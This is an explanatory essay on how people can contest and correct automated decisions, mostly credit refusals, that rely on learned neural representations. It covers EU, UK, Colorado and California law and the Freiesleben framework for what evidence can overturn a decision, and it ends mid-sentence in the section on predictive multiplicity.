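# Contesting and correcting automated decisions made from learned representations

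## What can be contested when a model decides from a learned representation?

Banks, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or an account. In older systems, analysts chose the facts that the model would weigh, such as income or years in a job, and a refused applicant could at least ask about each of them. Many newer systems use a neural network to turn a person's data into a learned representation, a list of numbers that the model computes from its input and uses to make the decision. The numbers get their meaning from training rather than from anyone's specification. The person affected by the decision may therefore be refused partly because of quantities that nobody chose and few people can interpret. Whether that person can get the decision corrected depends on where the mistake is and on what the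 decision maker, the organisation that uses the model and answers for its decisions, has set up for correcting it.

Some lenders already make decisions from learned representations. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank says its nuFormer model combines structured and textual attributes of transactions. According to Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026), nuFormer is live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil. PYMNTS, in *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), reported that Affirm, which lends to American shoppers at the checkout, had started to use a model based on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Affirm's new model approves some people whom its earlier models declined, including people with no FICO score, the usual US credit rating. Nubank makes a similar claim about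 nuFormer. Some applicants therefore benefit from the harder-to-read models and would lose their loans if lenders simply went back to the old ones.

### From bank statement to refusal

An invented lender makes the steps easier to follow. It scores each applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.2 × years in job + r

Income and debt are in units of €10,000. The lender computes the last term, r, from a learned representation of the text in the applicant's bank transactions. The lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. One applicant earns €30,000 a year (3.0), owes €15,000 (1.5) and has been in her job for one year, and her r is −0.3. Her score is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the lender refuses her.

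Real systems are more complicated, but they can also mix named facts with a learned term. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the digital bank Revolut, describes nuFormer as joining a learned representation of transactions to the hand-made features of an existing model.

| Stage | In the example | What the applicant can see |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Payslips, loan balances, bank transactions | Nearly all of it, in her own papers and banking app |
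| Recorded facts | Income 3.0, debt 1.5, one year in the job, stored transaction text | Her own application form; the lender's version only if the lender shows it |
| Learned representation | A few hundred numbers computed from the text | Nothing, and a printout would not help her |
| Score | 0.2, of which r contributes −0.3 | Only what the lender discloses |
| Threshold | 1.0 | Only what the lender discloses |
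| Outcome | Refusal | The refusal letter |

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the same chain in symbols. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It would settle for p(x), the probability of repayment given the applicant's true features x, but it doesn't know that either. It has only recorded values, x̃, which may contain mistakes, and a model's estimate of the probability, p̂. It approves the applicant when p̂(x̃) is greater than a threshold τ. For the invented lender, the score corresponds to p̂ and 1.0 corresponds to τ.

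The symbols distinguish errors that look identical in a refusal letter. The record can be wrong, or the estimate can differ from the probability that the facts warrant. Even when both are perfect, some people with a low probability of repaying would have repaid. The threshold determines how many such mistakes the bank will tolerate, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat setting it as an ethical choice, which more data cannot settle.

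### Why r is hard to challenge

PRAGMA, Revolut's family of models, shows roughly where a number like r comes from. The software breaks every event in a customer's history into a field name, a value and a time. It sorts amounts into percentile buckets and splits payment descriptions into fragments of words. During training, the software hides some of these pieces and the network learns to fill them in, using 24 billion events from 26 million user records, without anyone specifying which patterns to look for. For each customer, the trained network produces a list of 192, 512 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the size of the model, and a linear model fitted to those numbers can then predict default. The invented lender uses the smallest size and computes r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₉₂z₁₉₂, where the z's are the representation and the w's are weights fitted to past loans.

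A lender has good reason to want such a term. On Revolut's credit-scoring task, the largest PRAGMA model, after further training for the task, beat the bank's existing model by 130% on a measure of how well a model picks out the few customers who default. Giving the medium-sized model a ready-made text encoder to read payment descriptions better improved its score by 16%. These are offline tests, and Revolut publishes only relative gains, so the absolute accuracy is unknown. But the results suggest that the text carries information about repayment that the structured fields lack.

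The z's have no names, however, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect any. The list is a point in a space with 192 axes. Rotating the axes and the weights together can change every z, but it leaves r the same, because (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z for any rotation Q. An applicant who learned that her seventeenth number was 0.8 would have learned nothing she could dispute.

Training might still have made some of the numbers correspond to recognisable ideas, and researchers have looked for this, mostly in language models. Individual neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. The usual hypothesis, set out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network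 meant to separate these features. It rewrites the numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each remaining entry should stand for one thing. Opinions differ on how well this works. The text-detector paper calls the resulting features highly monosemantic (having one meaning each), whereas *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) holds that they routinely mix concepts, and attributes the mixing to things that occur together in the training data.

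That last finding probably carries over from language to bank records, though this is an inference, and if it does, it matters for a lender. If irregular income from many clients and repayments to short-term lenders often appear in the same accounts, one dimension could come to track both. A freelance translator who has never taken a short-term loan would then lose points as if she had, even though everything in the lender's files was accurate.

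She also never supplied r. She gave her income, debt and employment on the application form, but r was computed from text that came from her bank, the people who paid her and payment processors. Much of that text is ambiguous. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026), a paper from the business lender Slope, reports that roughly a third of the money coming into the accounts it studies arrives as generic transfers. A monthly payment over Zelle, a US transfer network, might be a client's retainer, a loan or the owner's own money, and the description often doesn't show which. The account holder could explain it in one sentence, but the process includes no step for asking them.

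Lenders have complaints too. Wu and Huang call general-purpose representations "opaque to credit policy" and built a model that instead outputs the probability that a given payment arrives on a given day, which an analyst can check against what happened. Their credit test compares the model with Slope's older method of detecting regular payments, so it doesn't show what a lender would gain or lose by choosing the model over a representation like PRAGMA's.

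Not every refusal is due to r. Without r, the applicant in the example would score 0.5, which is still too low. But an applicant whose named facts add up to 1.2 would be refused solely because of the same −0.3.

### Four targets of correction

The applicant might have any of four things in her sights, and they call for different evidence and different repairs.

Of the things she can contest, a recorded fact is the easiest to understand. Suppose the €15,000 of debt includes a €10,000 car loan that she paid off in the spring. With debt at 0.5, her score is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0, and the lender should approve her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a bank's automated system denies a woman a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error or out-of-date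 data. The formula for the ratio might also be incorrect, in which case every fact on file is right and there is nothing in the file to correct.

An incorrect formula is an error in the reasoning, which includes the weights, the way the network computes the representation, and the assumption that patterns in past customers hold for this one. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The record is accurate and the general pattern is sound, but the pattern does not apply to him. The freelance translator is in much the same position, except that she cannot see the pattern she would have to argue against.

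She could also contest the training data behind the reasoning, meaning the histories the lender used to fit its weights and its network. Her own history may be among them. Removing one person out of millions would probably leave her score at 0.2, so contesting the training data usually has more to do with privacy than with getting the loan. It is also hard in practice to know whether one's data is there at all. The PRAGMA paper describes its training records as pseudonymised in one place and fully anonymised in another, and European data-protection law treats the two quite differently.

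Finally, the applicant can contest the decision itself. A loan officer could consider her newly signed permanent contract, which the formula has no term for, and approve the loan even though the score is still 0.2. The record, the weights and the network stay the same, so the next applicant in her position gets a refusal.

### Contesting, recourse, rectification and erasure

To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong after it has been made, so that somebody reviews it and, where warranted, reverses it. Recourse refers to the changes a person could make to get a better decision in future, taking the present one as valid. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, a loan applicant seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and wants to change both that fact and the decision, whereas an applicant contesting the decision holds that she would have repaid and wants it corrected.

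A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the decision to differ, and it can serve as advice or as proof of a mistake. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "If your debt had been €5,000, we would have approved you." If she owes €15,000, she can pay off €10,000 and apply again. If she already owes only €5,000, the explanation proves that the lender used the wrong figure. A lender that automatically presents the explanation as advice will steer an applicant in the second situation toward repaying a debt that does not exist.

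Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because the applicant trusts the decision and the advice, and contesting as adversarial, because the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error.

Rectification means correcting an inaccurate record about a person. It may give grounds for contesting a decision, but it is a separate act, because the lender can change 1.5 to 0.5 in its database and leave last month's refusal standing until someone runs the score again. Erasure means deleting data held about a person. Deleting a customer's history from a database doesn't affect a network that has already learned from it, because the network keeps an adjustment to its weights rather than a copy of the file in a known place. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. It is exact if the resulting model has the same distribution as one trained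 without the data, and approximate if someone adjusts the existing model to behave roughly like one trained without it.

### How much should "contestability" cover?

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable system broadly, as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, during design and development as well as after a decision. The paper collects features and working practices from earlier research that help make systems contestable. By this definition, a consumer group is already contesting a system if it objects, before launch, to scoring people on the text of their bank transactions.

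Huang and Grote define contestability much more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Revoking includes reviewing the decision, correcting it or running it again. They assume that the person is a layperson and, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. They would treat the consumer group's objection as a matter of justification, which concerns the use of the model on everybody. Developers and institutions have to establish that justification, whereas a refused person who contests a decision has to find the error. Huang and Grote separate justification from contestability because the information that justifies a model for a whole population may be useless to one applicant.

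That seems right, and the narrow definition can also be checked case by case, by asking whether the applicant received usable information. But she needs more than information, because she could have proof that her car loan is gone and nobody to send it to. Huang and Grote allow for this with the phrase "as a basis", which leaves the legal and institutional background to come from elsewhere. For a person with a refusal letter, contestability is better understood as the ability to challenge the decision and have it reviewed and, where warranted, reversed.

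The broad view is older, though it did not begin with applicants. Hirsch and colleagues wrote about "designing contestability" in a 2017 paper on machine learning in mental health. As Alfrink and colleagues summarise it, the aim was to let the humans in charge of a system step in before its decisions took effect. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes that work, which serves expert users of decision-support tools, from designing ways for people to object to decisions about them. The phrase "contestability by design" appears in Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), which starts from the legal right to human intervention and points out two weaknesses in it. People may lack the information they need to use the right, and the human who intervenes may bring in biases of their own. Almada concludes that the means of contesting must be a requirement at each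 stage of a system's life.

For a term like r, even the narrow kind of contestability depends on such early choices. Before anyone applies, the lender decides whether to keep the transactions that went into each score and the version of the network that processed them. If it stores only the −0.3, even a willing reviewer cannot trace it to the payments behind it.

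## Which corrections does the law give a person?

The law in Europe and in parts of the United States gives the refused applicant a firm right to correct a wrong debt figure, but much weaker rights over the −0.3 that the lender's network computed from her bank transactions. In the EU, her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of data about identifiable people since May 2018. Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The United States has no general federal counterpart, but two states have rules on "automated decision-making technology" that take effect on 1 January 2027. California issued its rules as regulations under its consumer privacy act. Colorado's are in a statute, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making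 Technology*, 2026). It replaces a broader AI act of 2024 that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

### Facts on file

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can obtain a copy of the data that an organisation holds about her. Article 16 obliges the organisation to correct inaccurate data without undue delay and to complete incomplete data, if need be by adding a statement from her. Article 18 lets her demand that the organisation stop using disputed data for most purposes while it checks them. If it corrects the data, Article 19 obliges it to notify everyone to whom it gave the old version, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

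This works well for correcting the record of the paid-off car loan. But none of these articles requires the lender to recalculate the score, so the applicant must apply again or contest the refusal under other provisions.

An added statement may help her less than it seems to. She could attach a note explaining that a monthly transfer is a client's retainer, and a loan officer could read it. But the network takes only transaction text as input, so the note won't change r unless the lender finds a way to feed it in.

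Colorado links the right to correct data more closely to the decision. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for instructions for correcting "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data used in the decision, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. According to the law firm Ogletree's summary of the state's August 2026 draft rules, an employer would have to correct the data in its existing systems and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. The employer could ask for documents but would have to explain why it needed them.

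Those details may still change. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, but the revised draft kept the January date.

California's privacy act gives people a general right to correct their personal information, but Zweifel-Keegan points out that the state's new regulations on automated decisions do not mention correction.

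### Inferences and scores

An inference is a conclusion that a person or a model draws from facts, such as "this customer is likely to default". European law counts many inferences as personal data, which gives people access to them but not necessarily the right to have them changed.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar problem in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script. It held that the answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. But he could not use the right to rectification to improve his answers afterwards, because a wrong answer is an accurate record of what he knew on the day. The comments would be inaccurate if, for example, they did not record what the examiner had concluded.

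If the same reasoning holds for scores, the applicant has very little to rectify. She could demand a correction if the network computed −0.3 but the database showed −0.5. If the database also shows −0.3, its record of the network's output is accurate, however good a borrower she is. But a lender that stores "unreliable payer" in her file and treats it as a fact about her has arguably recorded something false, and Article 16 has no exception for falsehoods produced by a model. *Nowak* does not settle which view is right for a prediction about the future.

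Colorado's legislators did settle it. Under section 6-1-1705(1)(c), the new correction right "does not require correction of opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations." The right therefore covers the debt figure but not r, which is a component of a score.

The line is defensible, because nobody can show on the day of the application that a forecast of repayment is false, and a lender could hardly use a forecast it had to negotiate with every customer. But the decision maker largely determines, perhaps without intending to, which side of the line a given piece of information falls on. If the lender keeps a field called "irregular income" and fills it in wrongly, the translator from the earlier example can have it corrected. If the lender drops the field and a network picks up the same pattern from her transaction text, she can correct only the text, which is already accurate.

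Colorado's drafters tried to make up for some of it through disclosure. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a refusal notice to identify any inference that was a principal reason for the decision, and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant because of inferences about socioeconomic status that the system drew from employment history and location, and the employer would have to tell the applicant this. If the reason was a risk score, the notice would have to give the score (82 out of 100 in another example) and the data it came from.

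Taken literally, the law would put any decision maker that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons in breach. That would be a serious problem for a lender whose 192 numbers are unlabeled. The lender could probably avoid this requirement by calling r a score, because the provision on scores requires the lender to provide the number and the underlying data but not to explain what the number means.

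Loan applicants may learn even less. Under the same draft, a creditor that refuses a personal loan and sends the notice required by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not also have to send Colorado's detailed account of reasons. It would only have to add information about the system, the sources of data and the person's rights. The federal notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, but no separate rule requires it to name inferences.

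California's regulations let a person find out how the system processed their information, including, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the parameters and the specific output. That would let the applicant see the −0.3. It is less clear whether she could then use the general right to correct to challenge it. California's privacy act counts inferences drawn to build a profile as personal information, so she could at least argue that the right applies, which she could not do under Colorado's new statute.

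In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h), which entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret may not simply refuse to answer. It must disclose the secret to the competent authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

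Under the judgment, a complex formula also doesn't count as an explanation, because the person has to be able to understand which of her data the system used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it works well for the debt figure but less well for r. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that a debt of €5,000 would have led to approval, without mentioning that her transaction text had lowered her score by 0.3.

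National courts have begun to apply this. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation, Rijo reports. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, to explain how it had calculated an individual score, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Such orders let a person see an inference, but the person still needs some other right to have it removed.

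### Does correction or deletion reach the model?

Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have data about her erased on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. With a learned system, she might want two things erased. One is her own representation, the 192 numbers the lender computed about her. If the lender stores them under her customer number, they relate to an identifiable person and are almost certainly personal data. The other is whatever the network's weights retain from her history, on which regulators have disagreed.

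Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relations between them. On this view, merely storing such a model is not processing of personal data, so people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The training still has to be lawful.

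The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not accept that as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries. The test covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

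The two documents differ mainly over what it means for weights to "contain" something. The Hamburg authority looked at the form of storage and found no record of anybody. The Board asked what a person with access to the model could extract from it. The Board's approach seems better, since a model that outputs someone's address on request exposes her just as a database would. It also makes the answer depend on evidence about the particular model. A lender's network that outputs a few hundred numbers may leak much less than a chatbot, but the lender would have to show that.

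False statements pose a problem for both positions. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. In March 2025 the group complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, in a story that included true details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story, but noyb argued that the false story might remain in the model.

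Presumably no document in the training data contained that accusation, so deleting his records might not have removed it. Hamburg's view entitles him to a correct output from OpenAI, while noyb's extends the duty of accuracy to the system that produces the output. It is unclear whether either authority has since ruled on its complaint. The largest Italian case against OpenAI does not settle the question, because a Rome court annulled the €15 million fine on jurisdictional grounds in 2026, as PPC Land reports.

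Regulators can go further than individuals. Under the Board's opinion, an authority might order a developer to erase an unlawfully built model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed from its users' pictures. Such an order punishes a developer or undoes its project, but it is of little use to someone who wants one wrong association about herself removed. Colorado's new consumer rights include neither deletion nor retraining.

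### The decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. European regulators read it as a prohibition, so an organisation needs an exception to make such a decision. Rijo lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express her view, and a way to contest the decision.

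The word "solely" leaves a loophole when one company computes a score and a clerk at another acts on it. The *Schufa* ruling (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 largely closed it. Schufa, a credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would be left with a bank that could not explain the score and a bureau that claimed it had not made a decision.

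How this applies to a single learned term is an open question. If the hypothetical lender bought r from an outside firm, an applicant whose named facts came to 1.2 could argue that r alone had decided her case, but an applicant who would have failed regardless of r could not.

Other lawmakers have drawn the boundary elsewhere. The table shows the main differences, based on Rijo for Europe and Zweifel-Keegan for the American states.

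| Rules | Which decisions they cover | What the person can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, a way to contest | Different safeguards where a law authorises the decision |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 | Much the same decisions | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest | Automated decisions are now generally lawful, except where they use sensitive data such as health |
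| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Decisions in which the system's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Correction of facts, human review and reconsideration | Review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Decisions in which the system substantially replaces human judgment | Either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision | Larger or data-heavy businesses only, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions |

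A lender could therefore avoid Article 22 and California's rules by having a loan officer review the score before refusing a loan, provided the officer really weighs the case. Colorado's statute would still protect the applicant if the officer relied on the score, because it also covers systems that only "guide" or "assist".

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, over the suspension and removal of drivers from its platform. The case started in France in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. It also found that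 Uber had told drivers too little about how these decisions were made.

Uber denies part of this. It says it has never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Sterling wrote that Uber would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has done so. The authority says Uber has stopped the practice.

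Uber's breach was letting software decide, so it wronged drivers in the same way whether or not they had committed fraud. The fine does not repay drivers' lost income. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

Article 22, the provision behind the fine, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a company may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Their compromise reportedly drops the rewrite of Article 22. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according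 to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second European right, though its status is less certain. It entitles a person to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring and applies even when a human made the decision based on the system's output. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The 2026 amendments grew out of a Commission proposal to postpone the chapter on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it kept its date, but its scope depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system. A refused applicant would therefore be unwise to rely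 on it alone for now.

Colorado's right to review has a different weakness, in that only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, if the violation can be fixed and was not knowing or repeated. The act creates no new right to sue. An applicant whose lender ignores her request can complain to the state, but the state might not pursue the complaint.

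If she does get her review, the standard is fairly demanding on paper. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also understand the system's inputs and the main factors behind the result, but not its source code. For r, a loan officer would need to be able to tell what in the transaction text lowered the score.

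## What evidence is enough to overturn a decision?

Colorado's reviewers will have to consider a refused applicant's evidence, but that duty does not determine how strong the evidence must be. Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding the decision maker to its own standards. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, and it has chosen how much risk to accept. An applicant who shows that refusing her departs from that policy gives the bank a strong reason to reverse its decision. The proposal suits ordinary disputes, most of which end in negotiation rather than in court.

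### Correct in fact and correct on the evidence

The framework compares the bank's actual decision with two ideals. The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank cares about y but cannot yet observe it. The epistemically correct decision is the best the bank could make from the applicant's true features, x. It approves her if her true probability of repayment, p(x), is above the threshold τ. The actual decision applies the same threshold to the bank's estimate of that probability, p̂(x̃).

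Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8, and an applicant whose true probability of repayment is 0.7 would have repaid. Refusing her is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The bank accepted such mistakes when it set the threshold. "Normative" here refers only to whatever principle the bank has committed itself to, good or bad.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four levels of contestability by how strong a ground each gives for reversal.

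| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features warrant | Wrong feature values; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for some set of features close to hers | A counterfactual or Anchors explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |
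| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong at some point close to hers | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

If the record is accurate, the lower three levels form a logical chain. An epistemically incorrect decision about a person is also an error somewhere in her neighbourhood, and a wrong decision implies a wrong estimate. Normative contestability is not part of this chain. A bank might refuse a loan to someone whose features warranted one but who would have lost her job and defaulted. The evidence would not have justified rejecting her, even though the refusal was in fact correct.

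### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model's output would let people challenge it. A person compares the explanation with a rule of thumb, such as "near-identical applicants should get the same decision" or "asking for a bigger loan shouldn't help", and a conflict suggests a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a conflict with a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records. Their decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. They had let the tree grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time in data where 70% of the borrowers were good risks.

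Even when two similar cases do deserve the same decision, a conflict between them doesn't show which decision is wrong. In a simplified version of the problem, a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The bank's model estimates 2x for applicants below x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. A counterfactual explanation shows that at x = 0.26 the estimate would have been 0.52 and the bank would have approved. The two cases are nearly identical and deserve the same decision, so one of the decisions must be wrong. The refusal was correct, and the mistake is the approval at x = 0.26, where the true probability is far below the threshold.

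LIME, a method that fits a straight line to a model's outputs around one person, can give even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. For an applicant at x = 0.6 in the same example, the line slopes downward although the true probability rises with x. The model's estimates are therefore wrong (it gives 0.9 at x = 0.55, for instance), but everyone within 0.1 of this applicant deserves approval and receives it, so none of those decisions needs changing.

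The Anchors method looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. In the German data, a loan longer than 31 months combined with certain kinds of checking account led to refusal in all 83 training cases. Someone might object that good savings are reason enough to approve such a loan. The paper argues that this conflict, too, shows only an error in a nearby case, but its counterexample is less convincing than the other two. Its rule of thumb doesn't apply to the person in question, because it covers people below 0.5 and she is at 0.55. If a truly sufficient reason did apply to her, a decision that contradicted it would be wrong, and she wouldn't need an anchor to show it. But few rules of thumb are truly sufficient. For example, a high salary seems to be enough for a loan until you learn about the applicant's debts.

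All of this also assumes that the applicant can compare the explanation with her own intuition. She can do that for the size of a loan, but she has no intuition about the seventeenth number in the model's learned representation of her.

A strange explanation may still be enough to justify a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies a review (the triggering standard) from evidence that justifies reversing the decision (the overturn standard). Their account of contestability uses the triggering standard. The applicant whom the tree would have approved for a larger loan probably meets it. A reviewer, unlike the applicant, can find out whether a neighbour's wrongful approval is the explanation.

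### Wrong facts and missing facts

Proof that a recorded fact is wrong, as with the paid-off car loan, can meet the standard for overturning a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the bank's decision rule is epistemically correct and gives a different answer for the applicant's true features than for the recorded ones, the original decision was incorrect. The bank could reject this conclusion only by questioning the model it relies on.

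To find out whether a mistake matters, she needs what the paper calls what-if access, which lets her submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's output for each. She also needs to know what is on file. Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual explanation is a poor way to learn this, because clerical errors are more or less random and the explanation may concern a different field from the one with the error. Asking her to check the record would find the error more reliably and with less effort.

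Sometimes the record is accurate but incomplete. A student accused of cheating might produce evidence the detection software didn't use, such as handwritten notes and a version history of her essay. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence "overruling" if taking it into account would change the epistemically correct decision. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that, on average, an ideal model with more features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than one with fewer.

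The theorem holds for a simple count of errors only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.8 has 300 applicants who look alike, of whom 270 would repay. It approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 200 who would all repay and 100 of whom 70 would. The lender now refuses the 100, and its mistakes rise to 70. It is still better off, because a threshold of 0.8 treats a default as four times as bad as a lost customer, and by that measure its losses fall from 120 to 70. But 70 people who would have repaid are now refused loans. More evidence serves the decision maker's goals, which is all the framework needs, but it may or may not serve applicants as a group.

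An applicant who brings her own evidence is in a better position because she will usually bring only what helps her, though that also gives the lender a reason to be cautious. The lender rarely has a model that includes the new facts, so the applicant has to argue for how much they should count. *Transparency as design publicity*, a paper on justifying opaque algorithms, notes that the information needed for a more accurate model may be too expensive to collect, or impossible to collect in a morally acceptable way. These are fair reasons for leaving a fact out of the model, but much weaker reasons for ignoring it once the applicant has provided it.

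For a learned term like r, what-if access could help to estimate how much a missing fact would change the score. Consider the applicant whose named facts add up to 1.2 and whom the lender refuses because r is −0.3. Her transaction text accurately records a generic transfer every month but doesn't show that it is a client's retainer, which her invoices prove. The lender could run the network again with the payment described as a retainer. If r rose to −0.1, her score would be 1.1 and she would pass. The result would be a rough guide at best, because a network may respond unpredictably to edited histories, but a loan officer would have more than an impression to base a decision on.

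### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that any model that makes errors could in principle have made them about different people, so the disagreement isn't a sign of careless work.

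The set of equally good models is called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives the usual definition, which includes every model whose error is within a small margin of a baseline model's. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include the models that the same selection process could have produced with different choices, so that all of them are consistent with both the data and the developers' knowledge of the field.

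Suppose a bank trains 20 such models and, for one applicant, 7 approve and 13 refuse. There is one epistemically correct decision for her, though nobody knows which it is. If she should get the loan, 13 of the 20 models are wrong about her, a share of 0.65. If she shouldn't, 7 are wrong, a share of 0.35. Either way, a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 0.35 chance of being wrong. In general,

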